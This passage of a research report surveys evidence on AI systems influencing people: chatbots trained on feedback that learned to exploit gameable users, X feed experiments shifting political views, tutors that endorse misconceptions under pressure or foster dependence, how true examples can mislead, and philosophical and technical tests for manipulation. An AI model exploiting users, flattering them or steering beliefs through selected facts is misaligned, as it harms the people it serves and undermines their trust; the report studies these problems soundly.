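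The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training, not size. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users as much as the smallest chatbots. The training method probably mattered too. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the top and bottom sixteenth, so one rare harmful reply could have a large effect if a user loved it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model that rarely produced a harmful reply was rarely rewarded for one.

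A model's behaviour before training was a poor predictor of what it would learn. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all treated the two groups alike at first. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model exploited gameable users more than much smaller models did.

### What a feed did to real users

Both chatbot studies relied on simulated users. For feeds there is now good experimental evidence from real ones.

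In 2023, people on X could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the study and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

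Switching on the algorithm moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

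Switching the algorithm off didn't produce the opposite effect. The same measure moved by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Switching it on or off had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation).

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. If these people had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had never left it.

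The algorithm had therefore changed a habit, and that habit kept bringing users the content after the algorithm was switched off. In this report's terms, the learner state had moved. Switching off a steerer can restore the old feed, but it doesn't return the learner to the baseline, so an experiment that only switches an algorithm off could easily show no effect even if the algorithm had changed its users a great deal.

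This may be what happened on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues describe a large experiment in which academics and Meta replaced users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. People spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. They had all used the algorithm before the experiment, and they kept the accounts they followed. A 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook altogether did reduce polarisation. This fits the explanation, because leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

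The explanation isn't proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The evidence on followed accounts also comes from fewer people, including only 556 who started on the chronological feed. The shift in attitudes seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. And Meta's platforms may simply have had a weaker effect than X did.

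A separate experiment on X changed the content of people's feeds directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved such posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds. 1,256 people completed the study.

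People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group with unaltered feeds. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that hostility between parties in the US took about three years to change by that much. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but these effects were gone by the end of the study. The researchers surveyed people the day after the week ended, so it's unclear how long the change in warmth lasted.

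| Experiment | Change to the feed | Views on policy and events | Hostility to the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, algorithm on | Chronological to algorithmic | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No detectable change |
| X, algorithm off | Algorithmic to chronological | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm off | Algorithmic to chronological | No detectable change | No detectable change |
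| X, re-ranked | Fewer hostile posts | Not a main outcome | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| X, re-ranked | More hostile posts | Not a main outcome | 2.5 degrees colder |

These results are compatible because switching X's algorithm on or off changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment and news, while the extension targeted the posts most likely to affect hostility. A feed can change how people feel about their opponents, even though switching X's algorithm on in 2023 had no measurable effect on those feelings.

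### Why a shift in attitudes doesn't prove manipulation

The X experiment shows that a feed algorithm changed people's political views, but not that it selected posts because they would have this effect. The same posts might well have been the best choice even if users' views couldn't change. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. A system that only predicted the next click could have favoured the same popular posts and changed users' attitudes as a side effect.

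Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on, but people may have used X more because their views had changed or because the posts were livelier. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, feelings towards the other party changed with no detectable effect on time spent, reposts or likes, so changing them brought no visible reward. This is only weak evidence that no reward exists, because an experiment on about a thousand people would miss the sort of gain, well under 1%, that matters to a large platform. To find out, an auditor would have to test the system's incentives directly.

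A company could also steer its users on purpose. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on what a platform's owner wants, but their experiment doesn't show anyone's motives. They also cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners.

It is also unclear what changed in people's minds. Someone who thinks worse of Zelensky after seven weeks may have learned something true, believed something false or come to care about different things, and only the last is a preference shift. The change in which issues people thought most important is the most likely to be one, but it could also follow from new beliefs. Someone who comes to believe that crime is rising has a good reason to give it a higher priority.

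The direction of the shift also depends on the baseline. The study compared the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which reflects whom people had followed and how often those accounts post. The chronological feed had more than twice as many posts from news organisations, and one could describe the same result by saying that it kept people more liberal.

A system can also be influencing a user whose preferences stay the same. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system meets him, and would go back to his original preferences if it left him alone. The best policy under real-time reward is to keep showing him conspiracy videos, which earns a reward of 100 each time. Surveys before and after would find no change in his views, because the system kept him from returning to his original preferences.

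## When does an AI tutor mislead while it teaches?

A student asks a tutor to steer what she learns, and the tutor does so openly. But she can't judge most of a lesson until she has learned it, so the tutor can mislead her without her noticing.

Computer scientists study the choice of lessons under the name *machine teaching*. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe a teacher who knows the right answer and wants a learner to reach it from examples. If the teacher also knows the learner's update rule, U, it can work backwards from the state it wants and choose the set of examples D that minimises

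distance between U(D) and the target + cost of D

The cost might be the number of examples or the effort they demand of a student. The formula doesn't require the target to be true. Zhu and colleagues apply it to a geologist choosing rock samples for a class and to an attacker who sends a spam filter specially designed emails until it lets spam through.

### How true examples can teach something false

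Suppose every object has a measurement between 0 and 1, and counts as "high" at 0.5 or above and "low" below that. A student who doesn't know the cut-off sees some labelled examples, then guesses that it lies midway between the highest "low" example and the lowest "high" one.

She would need about 1,000 random examples to get within 0.001 of the cut-off. If she could choose which objects to ask about, she could keep halving the range and would need about ten. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs to show her only two, one just below it and one just above.

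| Lesson | "Low" example | "High" example | Student's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Badly chosen | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |

Every label in the second lesson is correct, yet the student will wrongly call everything from 0.325 up to 0.5 "high". With two correctly labelled examples, a teacher can move her guess of where "high" begins anywhere from 0.25 (by showing 0 and 0.5) to just under 0.75 (by showing 1 and something just below 0.5). A teacher who could lie about the labels could move it anywhere from 0 to 1. Requiring correct labels therefore only halves the range of false beliefs a teacher can teach. Zhu and colleagues define an honest teacher as one who always gives the correct label, so the teacher of the second lesson counts as honest.

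This false belief is easy to correct. One more true example, a "low" object at 0.45, moves the student's guess to 0.5. Students with textbooks, classmates and other teachers will come across many such examples. The danger is greater when one tutor supplies most of what a student sees.

### The cost of trusting the teacher

A very cautious student would refuse to guess. From the second lesson she would conclude only that the cut-off lies above 0.10 and no higher than 0.55, which is true. No set of true examples can mislead her, but she learns less from most lessons than a student who is willing to guess.

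A trusting student assumes the teacher has picked the most informative example available, one right at the cut-off. If a good teacher shows her a single "high" object at 0.51, she puts the cut-off at about 0.51. A student who instead took the midpoint between 0 and 0.51 would guess 0.255. This trust makes teaching efficient. Zhu and colleagues describe teaching models in which learners need fewer examples because they know how the teacher selects them.

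But if a careless teacher shows only a "high" object at 0.9, the trusting student puts the cut-off at about 0.9, while the midpoint student guesses 0.45 and is nearly right. A teacher who wanted to exploit the trusting student could make her believe the cut-off was anywhere from 0 to 1 with a single true example. To make her believe it was 0.2, for instance, the teacher would only have to show her a "low" object at 0.2.

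Children seem to make a similar inference. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* summarises experiments by Bonawitz and colleagues in which a teacher showed children one function of a toy that had several. These children then played almost exclusively with that function, while children who had seen no demonstration were more likely to discover the others. The demonstration was accurate, but the children may have assumed that the teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

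Instruction doesn't always limit what learners discover. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* reports a test of preschoolers with a four-function toy. Instruction reduced what the children discovered only when the teacher had also demonstrated a function first. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* adds that teachers can leave more room for experiment by making clear whether they expect exact imitation. An AI tutor could likewise tell a student that its examples don't cover everything.

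### What tutors get wrong

Real tutors do more than pick examples. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and sorted the possible harms into 11 dimensions. One covers false or slanted information. Most of the others concern how the student learns, such as whether the tutor does the student's thinking for them or encourages dependence. For example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 might ask whether x is 2. A tutor that replies with the right answer and the full working counts as unsafe, because it leaves the student with nothing to work out.

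The researchers turned ordinary problems into 3,135 single messages that each invited a particular failure. In one, a student asks for the steps to make PVC, without any explanation. They also built 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns in which the student grows more insistent, a technique they adapted from attempts to break chatbots' safety training.

Three language models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided by majority vote whether each tutor had shown the failure in question. Two doctoral students with teaching experience also labelled 900 single replies and 300 conversations. Hazra and colleagues report substantial agreement, with a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

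In their headline result, "pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% for single messages to 77.8% for conversations. These figures cover only one of the 11 dimensions, the student's relationship with the tutor. A tutor fails on this dimension if it presents itself as unquestionably correct, takes over the student's decisions or encourages emotional attachment.

Much of the rise may come from the scoring. When tested on a single message, a tutor has one chance to fail, but a conversation counts as a failure if the tutor fails at any point. If every reply had the same independent 17.7% chance of failing, 62% of five-turn conversations and 79% of eight-turn conversations would contain a failure. The judges also followed different instructions for conversations, and the students in them pushed harder. The result shows that insistent students can usually draw out this kind of failure eventually, but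 it is weak evidence that tutors get worse during an ordinary lesson.

The dimension closest to misleading a student covers invented facts, misleading explanations and one-sided claims. By contrast, its failure rate fell from 60.5% for single messages to 11.9% for conversations, even though conversations gave the models more chances to fail. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the added context helped the models stay factual.

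Ten of the 11 models were open-weight, and today's best models are far more capable. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, failed on information in 4% to 12% of single replies, depending on the subject, and in at most 6% of conversations. But it still failed on the relationship dimension in 88% to 93% of conversations, so better knowledge evidently doesn't stop a tutor from encouraging dependence.

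The study also scored whether the student seemed to understand more by the end, and found this in only 5.5% to 13.1% of conversations, depending on the model and subject. But the researchers seem to have written the student's messages before any tutor replied. A scripted student can't learn from even an excellent tutor, so these scores are a poor measure of teaching.

### Dropping a correction under pressure

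A student can also push a tutor into endorsing a mistake. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) define pedagogical sycophancy as when a tutor has reason to correct a false claim but endorses it or becomes vague about it after the student presses for agreement. Warmth and tact don't count as failures if the tutor still corrects the claim.

They collected 360 misconceptions from six subjects, including physics, economics and biology, and put each into a four-message conversation. The student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student applies pressure, and the tutor replies again. Only the last reply counts. The student applies pressure in one of three ways:

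- citing an authority, as in "my notes say I'm right"
- asking for reassurance, as in "please don't tell me I'm wrong"
- using advanced jargon from the wrong context, such as defending a mistake in elementary mechanics with talk of relativity

Each version came in three levels of confidence, from tentative to assertive. Kasneci and Kasneci kept 252 of the misconceptions for the main test and ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 2,268 conversations. The models endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.1% of the 4,529 usable replies.

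| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The overall rates are almost identical, but the weaknesses differ, so a developer who looked only at the totals would not know whether to train a tutor to handle upset students better or to resist irrelevant jargon. The student's confidence generally made little difference. The main exception was that Claude gave way to jargon 27.0% of the time when the student sounded least sure, about twice as often as at the other two confidence levels.

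The true failure rate is probably higher. The two models also judged the replies. Claude flagged 634 as failures, while GPT-5.2 flagged only 120, none of them its own. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and found that 520 were failures. They then checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and found ten more failures. If that proportion held for the other agreed replies, the overall rate would be about 23%. Many of these replies mixed correction with reassurance, so other readers might classify them differently.

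Every conversation in the study included some pressure, so there is no baseline for how often the models would have endorsed these misconceptions without it. Pressure does matter, because on the same misconceptions GPT-5.2 failed more than twice as often when the student wanted reassurance as when the student used jargon. The study involved no real students, and Kasneci and Kasneci say it doesn't show that the failures leave anyone with a lasting false belief.

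They suspect that training on human preferences contributes to the problem by rewarding agreeable conversation. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist learned to please its users in a similar way. In a tutor, this incentive conflicts with the student's request, since someone who asks to learn physics is also asking to be corrected, even when the correction is unwelcome.

Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that harsh correction can discourage students and that a tutor may reasonably follow a class's own conventions. A tutor can soften a correction, or return to the point later, without leaving the student believing that a wrong answer was right.

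### Withheld answers and useful simplifications

Every tutor leaves things out, and this misleads a student when she mistakes a selection for the whole. A student who asks for the value of x and gets a hint forms no false belief. She knows that the tutor is holding something back, can usually guess why, and can work out the answer or look it up. In the cut-off lesson, the teacher held back every example between 0.10 and 0.55, but the student didn't know this and treated the examples she saw as a fair guide.

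Hazra and colleagues treat giving away the answer as a harm. This makes sense for a student doing homework, but less for one checking a result she has already worked out. Whether a tutor should withhold an answer depends on what the student is trying to do, which the tutor could ask her.

Simplifications are harder to judge because they are, strictly speaking, false. Newton's formula for momentum ignores relativity, but for a car at 30 metres per second the error is about five parts in a thousand trillion. A student who relies on the formula will get every problem in an introductory course right. A simplification misleads when a tutor presents it as universal. In one of Hazra and colleagues' examples, a student who has just seen the ideal gas law asks whether it is always true for all gases. A tutor that said yes would turn a useful approximation into a false belief, which a short warning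 about high pressures would prevent.

In the jargon conversations, the tutor could also mislead a student by flatly contradicting her. A student who brings up relativity may be saying something true about very fast objects. The best tutor would explain where her point holds and why it doesn't make her answer to the problem correct.

A false example can sometimes teach the truth. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner who estimates the slope of a line but is wary of limited evidence, so its estimates are too close to zero. If the true slope is 1 and the learner sees the true point (1, 1), it might estimate 0.5. A teacher who knows this can show it the false point (1, 2) instead, and the learner will estimate exactly 1. Tian and colleagues' robot arm similarly exaggerated its own drift so that people would notice the drift.

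Exaggeration works only if the teacher has judged the learner correctly. Shown the same false point, a warier learner would settle on two thirds, and one that fully trusted the evidence would settle on 2. The lie may also be unnecessary, because the true point (10, 10) would bring the original learner, which gives more weight to points further out, to 0.99. Anyone who defends a tutor's exaggeration as good teaching should explain why no true example would have worked.

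### When teaching becomes indoctrination

A tutor that leaves a student with a wrong cut-off has misled her, but few people would say it had indoctrinated her. Philosophers of education have tried to explain the difference by looking at the teacher's intention, method, content or outcome, but each account faces counterexamples.

| Account | A teacher indoctrinates by | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
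| Intention | Wanting students to hold a belief whatever the evidence | A teacher sincerely thinks the official doctrine is well supported and wants pupils to follow the evidence, but they learn never to question it |
| Method | Drilling, discouraging questions or hiding rival views | Children learn their multiplication tables by drill |
| Content | Teaching doctrines that informed people dispute | A teacher presents evolution, which is well established, as something nobody may question |
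| Outcome | Leaving students unwilling to revise a belief when the evidence changes | A stubborn student leaves a fair and open class with a fixed belief |

The intention account is particularly awkward for AI tutors. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* argues that AI tools lack the mental states needed to make commitments or hold themselves to standards. If they also lack intentions, then on this account an AI tutor could never indoctrinate anyone, however closed-minded its students became. Looking instead at the intentions of the company or government behind the tutor would not always help, because training can produce a slant nobody intended.

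The method account covers a tutor that shuts down questions, but not one that welcomes every question and answers it with true but badly selected facts. The content account can't explain what is wrong with teaching a sound theory dogmatically. It also doesn't allow for a tutor that presents a disputed doctrine fairly by explaining who disputes it and why.

The outcome account suits AI tutors best because it doesn't require a theory of what goes on inside them. Its weakness is that any one student may be closed-minded for reasons unrelated to the tutor. Comparing many students who had the tutor with similar students who didn't would largely solve this problem, but it requires a way to measure how people respond to new evidence.

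This account also explains why the cut-off student was misled but not indoctrinated. When she saw a "low" object at 0.45, she moved her guess from 0.325 to 0.5. If her tutor had also taught her to ignore examples from anyone else, she would have kept the wrong cut-off however many true examples others showed her. Misleading teaching gives a student a false belief, while indoctrination, on this account, also gives her a habit that protects the belief from later evidence. The over-trust that Hazra and colleagues counted in tutors' replies could help form such a habit, but they judged only the replies, not their effect on students.

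Both benchmarks also mostly avoid the subjects where people worry about indoctrination. SafeTutors includes one-sided treatment of contested topics in its definitions, but all its problems come from mathematics, physics and chemistry. Kasneci and Kasneci include economics, but only claims that have a standard correction. A lesson on a civil war has to select from thousands of true facts, and there is no agreed standard for checking what the student concludes. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X showed that a feed's selection of posts can shift political views. A tutor's selection of facts might do the same, and students may be more trusting than people scrolling a feed.

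### What test scores leave out

Hazra and colleagues cite recent randomised trials in which AI tutoring matched or beat active classroom teaching on short-term learning gains. Such gains matter, but a test score doesn't show how a student came to hold her beliefs or whether she would revise them.

It can even make a misleading lesson look like a success. Suppose the cut-off student first believed that everything above 0.1 was "high". On a test with objects spread evenly from 0 to 1, she would get 60% right before the lesson with examples at 0.10 and 0.55, and 82.5% right after it. A trial would record a gain of 22.5 percentage points, although the lesson had taught her a false cut-off.

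El Salvador is extending AI tutoring nationwide. In December 2025, xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. In September 2026, President Nayib Bukele said that students in 171 pilot schools had done about as well in reading, mathematics and science as the German and Swedish averages in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The World Bank warned that these schools don't represent the whole system, as Minero (2026) reported in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*.

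The result is weak evidence of the tutors' effect. *Nayib Bukele* (El Salvador in English, 2026) reports that the government chose schools partly for their internet connections, infrastructure, teacher readiness and willingness to take part. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) reports that Bukele has said nobody should credit the scores to AI tutors alone, since the pilot changed several other things at once. Grok's contribution is even harder to isolate. The pilot had been running for a little over a year when students took the test in June 2026, so it began before the agreement with xAI, and two other companies are also helping to develop the tools.

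By October 2026 El Salvador's reform had reached 1,000 schools, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). A randomised trial there could measure how much the tutors raise scores. But students could earn the same marks in reading, mathematics and science whatever a tutor told them about the country's civil war or its current government.

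## What makes an influence manipulative?

A tutor could teach a class only true facts about a civil war but choose them so that the students side with the government. Some people would call that manipulation, and others would call it bad teaching. Philosophers usually place manipulation between two clearer kinds of influence. *Rational persuasion* means giving people reasons they can examine for themselves, while *coercion* means leaving them only one acceptable option.

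Plenty of influence falls between the two without being manipulation. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview gives the interviewer very little evidence of what they are like on an ordinary day, but hardly anyone would object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) covers several attempts to say what makes manipulation different, each of which explains some cases well and has trouble with others.

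### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. On their view, manipulating someone means influencing them in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation could say that 90% of people survive it, or that 10% die. There is some evidence that patients agree more often when they hear the survival figure. A patient who doesn't know about this effect can't allow for it.

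Guilt trips are harder to explain this way. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) discusses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice may see exactly what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels.

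Knowing about an influence doesn't always allow a person to discount it. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. It would be odd to say that her expertise makes it impossible to manipulate her this way. The example weakens one reply open to a defender of the hidden-influence view, which is that Mike didn't manipulate Janice because she knew about the pressure, could weigh it like anything else, and simply acted on a bad reason.

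Hidden influence can also be innocent. Someone might start taking a walk after dinner because a friend does, without noticing where the habit came from. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum don't count this as manipulation because they require the influence to be intentional, and the friend wasn't trying to change anyone.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, spotting it makes it disappear. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would no longer be manipulating the buyer once the buyer saw through him, although the salesman had done nothing differently. Klenk worries that governments would then find it easier to teach the public to spot tricks than to restrain the people who use them. Calling the salesman's attempt manipulative whether or not it works can solve this problem, but it doesn't help with Janice and Zaire, who saw what was happening and were influenced anyway.

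### Bypassing or misusing reason

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal adverts would do this if they worked as people imagine, by making viewers want a drink without thinking about it. Very little everyday manipulation works that way. A teenager whose friends push him to smoke thinks about it, and may conclude that he would lose his friends if he refused.

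Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, but the pictures aren't obviously manipulative. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) adds that people often accept what a trusted source tells them without consciously deliberating. People couldn't learn much from a teacher if they had to deliberate about everything the teacher said.

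A better version is that manipulators misuse people's reasoning. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife, and Othello draws the false conclusion himself. The philosopher Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving stops her with a lie. She does the right thing, but Irving has still manipulated her.

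This version needs an account of which reasons count. They might be whatever serves the person's interests, whatever follows from the person's own beliefs, or whatever morality requires. A charity advert that makes people feel guilty might help them do what morality requires while leading them to give more than they can afford.

### Faulty beliefs and feelings

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and a disastrous jealousy.

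A guilt trip also fits if the guilt is excessive, but people may disagree about whether it is. In Barnhill's example, Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. Noggle's 1996 version depends on what the influencer regards as faulty, so it implies that Mike isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which would make Mike a manipulator if Janice's guilt is in fact excessive. Only the objective standard could apply to a program that ranks posts, because the program has no opinion about which feelings are appropriate. To apply that standard, someone would have to decide which of the users' political feelings are appropriate.

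Nagging is a more direct counterexample. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month doesn't give his parents any false beliefs. They give in because they are tired. In 2020 Noggle revised his account to say that manipulators try to get people to make a mistake. In the 2025 version, a mistake can include acting against one's own better judgement. The parents make this kind of mistake if they give in while still thinking the phone is a bad idea. But if they have calmly decided that getting him the phone is worth it for some peace, they don't seem to have made a mistake.

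### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation, and many philosophers agree that people can manipulate others through pressure short of coercion.

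Manipulation doesn't require pressure, since Iago gets his way by trickery. Most people who write about pressure accept this and treat pressure as only one form of manipulation. But it isn't clear that pressure is always manipulative. A friend who says she would be hurt if you missed her wedding is putting pressure on you, but she is also telling you something you ought to consider. Joel Rudinow argued that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness they think will leave the other person unable to resist.

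Combining these ideas to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover most of the examples, but it wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Klenk adds the practical objection that they need different remedies. A clear notice about how to cancel a subscription would help a customer who had misunderstood the terms, but not one who understood them and gave up on the sixth screen of the cancellation form.

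### Not caring whether people see the reasons

Klenk's own account concerns how the influencer chooses a method. In the 2021 version, a person acts manipulatively if two things are true:

- they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by using a certain method
- they disregard whether that method shows the other person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it

Klenk first called this careless influence and later preferred "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care.

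The account works best where nobody meant to trick anyone. Suppose a website owner uses software that tests several page designs and keeps whichever sells the most subscriptions, and the winning design happens to make cancelling exhausting. The owner only wanted a design that sold subscriptions and didn't care how it did so, which is enough to make the owner's conduct manipulative. Klenk also applies the idea to software, judging a feature by its function. A "watch next video" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and not to show them reasons to watch.

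Mike told Janice all weekend that her parents would be afraid. He could say this was a reason, since they really would be, but he could have told her once. The repetition is easier to explain if he wanted to wear her down.

The main difficulty with the account is its breadth. A parent who gets a toddler into a coat by singing, without caring whether the toddler understands why coats are useful, counts as manipulating the toddler. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition. Most philosophers agree that it is sometimes justified, for example when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But if the same word covers singing to a toddler and defrauding a pensioner, calling an influence manipulative does little to help us decide whether to prevent it.

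Klenk also acknowledges a risk that all generative AI systems would count as manipulative. As an initial idea, Klenk suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a large difference as a sign of indifference. Someone would still have to work out what revealing reasons involves.

Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them essential, that an influence can have to varying degrees. Barnhill suggests that in practice we should ask which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and whether that feature is a problem. This seems the most promising approach for AI systems, because researchers can test for a particular feature without first agreeing on a definition.

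### Four things to look for in an AI system

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features of manipulation: the system has an incentive to change people, it intends to change them, they are unaware of what it is doing, and the change harms them.

To look for incentives, researchers can draw a *causal influence diagram*. Arrows run from causes to effects, and the diagram marks what the system chooses and what its training rewards. If a feed shows Alice two clips, one chain of arrows is

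first clip → Alice's taste → reward from the second clip

The feed has a *control incentive* over Alice's taste if such a chain runs from one of its choices, through her taste, to something its training rewards. Training on both rewards creates such a chain, but training on only the first clip's reward does not. Kasirzadeh and Evans used this kind of diagram to show why a recommender could gain by tampering with its users.

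A chain shows that a system can affect its reward by changing the person, but not that doing so would increase the reward. Over two steps, for example, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist yielded exactly as much reward as leaving him alone. There was a chain but no influence incentive, because one of the best policies left Bob unchanged. Establishing an influence incentive therefore also requires estimating the rewards.

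A developer can remove the incentive by restricting what the system can do or by heavily penalising influence. The developer can also hide the incentive by making the system plan as if Alice's taste could never change. Her taste may still change, but the system won't plan to change it. Even then, Carroll and colleagues warn that a company could reintroduce the pressure by repeatedly retraining and tuning its models and keeping whatever brings in the most profit.

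Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a narrow sense that doesn't require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects its objective. They also discuss two stricter definitions. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, roughly, a system intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and expected nothing else to serve its objective better. Under Ashton's, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A feed could therefore intend to show someone an angry post without intending to change that person's politics.

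Both definitions depend on the system's predictions, but many systems make no explicit prediction that anyone could inspect. Kasirzadeh and Evans's Q-learner, for instance, made no separate prediction of how its users' opinions would change.

Another approach, which doesn't require inspecting a system's internal workings, is to test whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could train one feed on simulated users whose tastes can change and another on users whose tastes are fixed. If only the first learned to begin with long runs of sports clips, that would be good evidence that it used the clips to change users' tastes. The copying opponent in the prisoner's dilemma met a similar standard, because copying did better than defection only when the learner could learn.

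*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of the influence or of how it works. The simplest test is to ask people whether a system changed them, but they may be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict what it will do. This is only a rough substitute, because Alice might correctly predict that her next clip will be about sports without knowing that the feed gains by making her a sports fan.

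Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. Janice's case is a problem for this argument. She didn't welcome the guilt trip, but she could still have gone to New York, so Mike didn't coerce her in the usual sense of leaving her only one acceptable choice.

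One test for harm is whether the person would have been better off if the system hadn't acted, but this requires a baseline, which is hard to choose. Another proposal is for designers to name a "delicate state", meaning the parts of a person, such as moods or beliefs, that the system should have no incentive to change. Someone has to decide which parts to include. A program that chooses maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe about maths, but the same students might object if it changed their views on religion.

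Each of the four features can be absent from manipulation and present in innocent influence.

| Feature | Manipulation without it | The feature without manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | A language model repeats a guilt trip it learned from novels, although its training never rewarded any effect on readers | A maths program's training rewards it for improving students' understanding |
| Intent | Joan's lavish gifts make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously mean them to | A scientist plans a talk to change the audience's minds with good evidence |
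| Covertness | Mike openly makes Janice feel guilty | Someone unknowingly picks up a friend's habit |
| Harm | Irving's lie keeps Tonya away from an abusive partner | A doctor gives honest advice, and the patient has a rare bad reaction |

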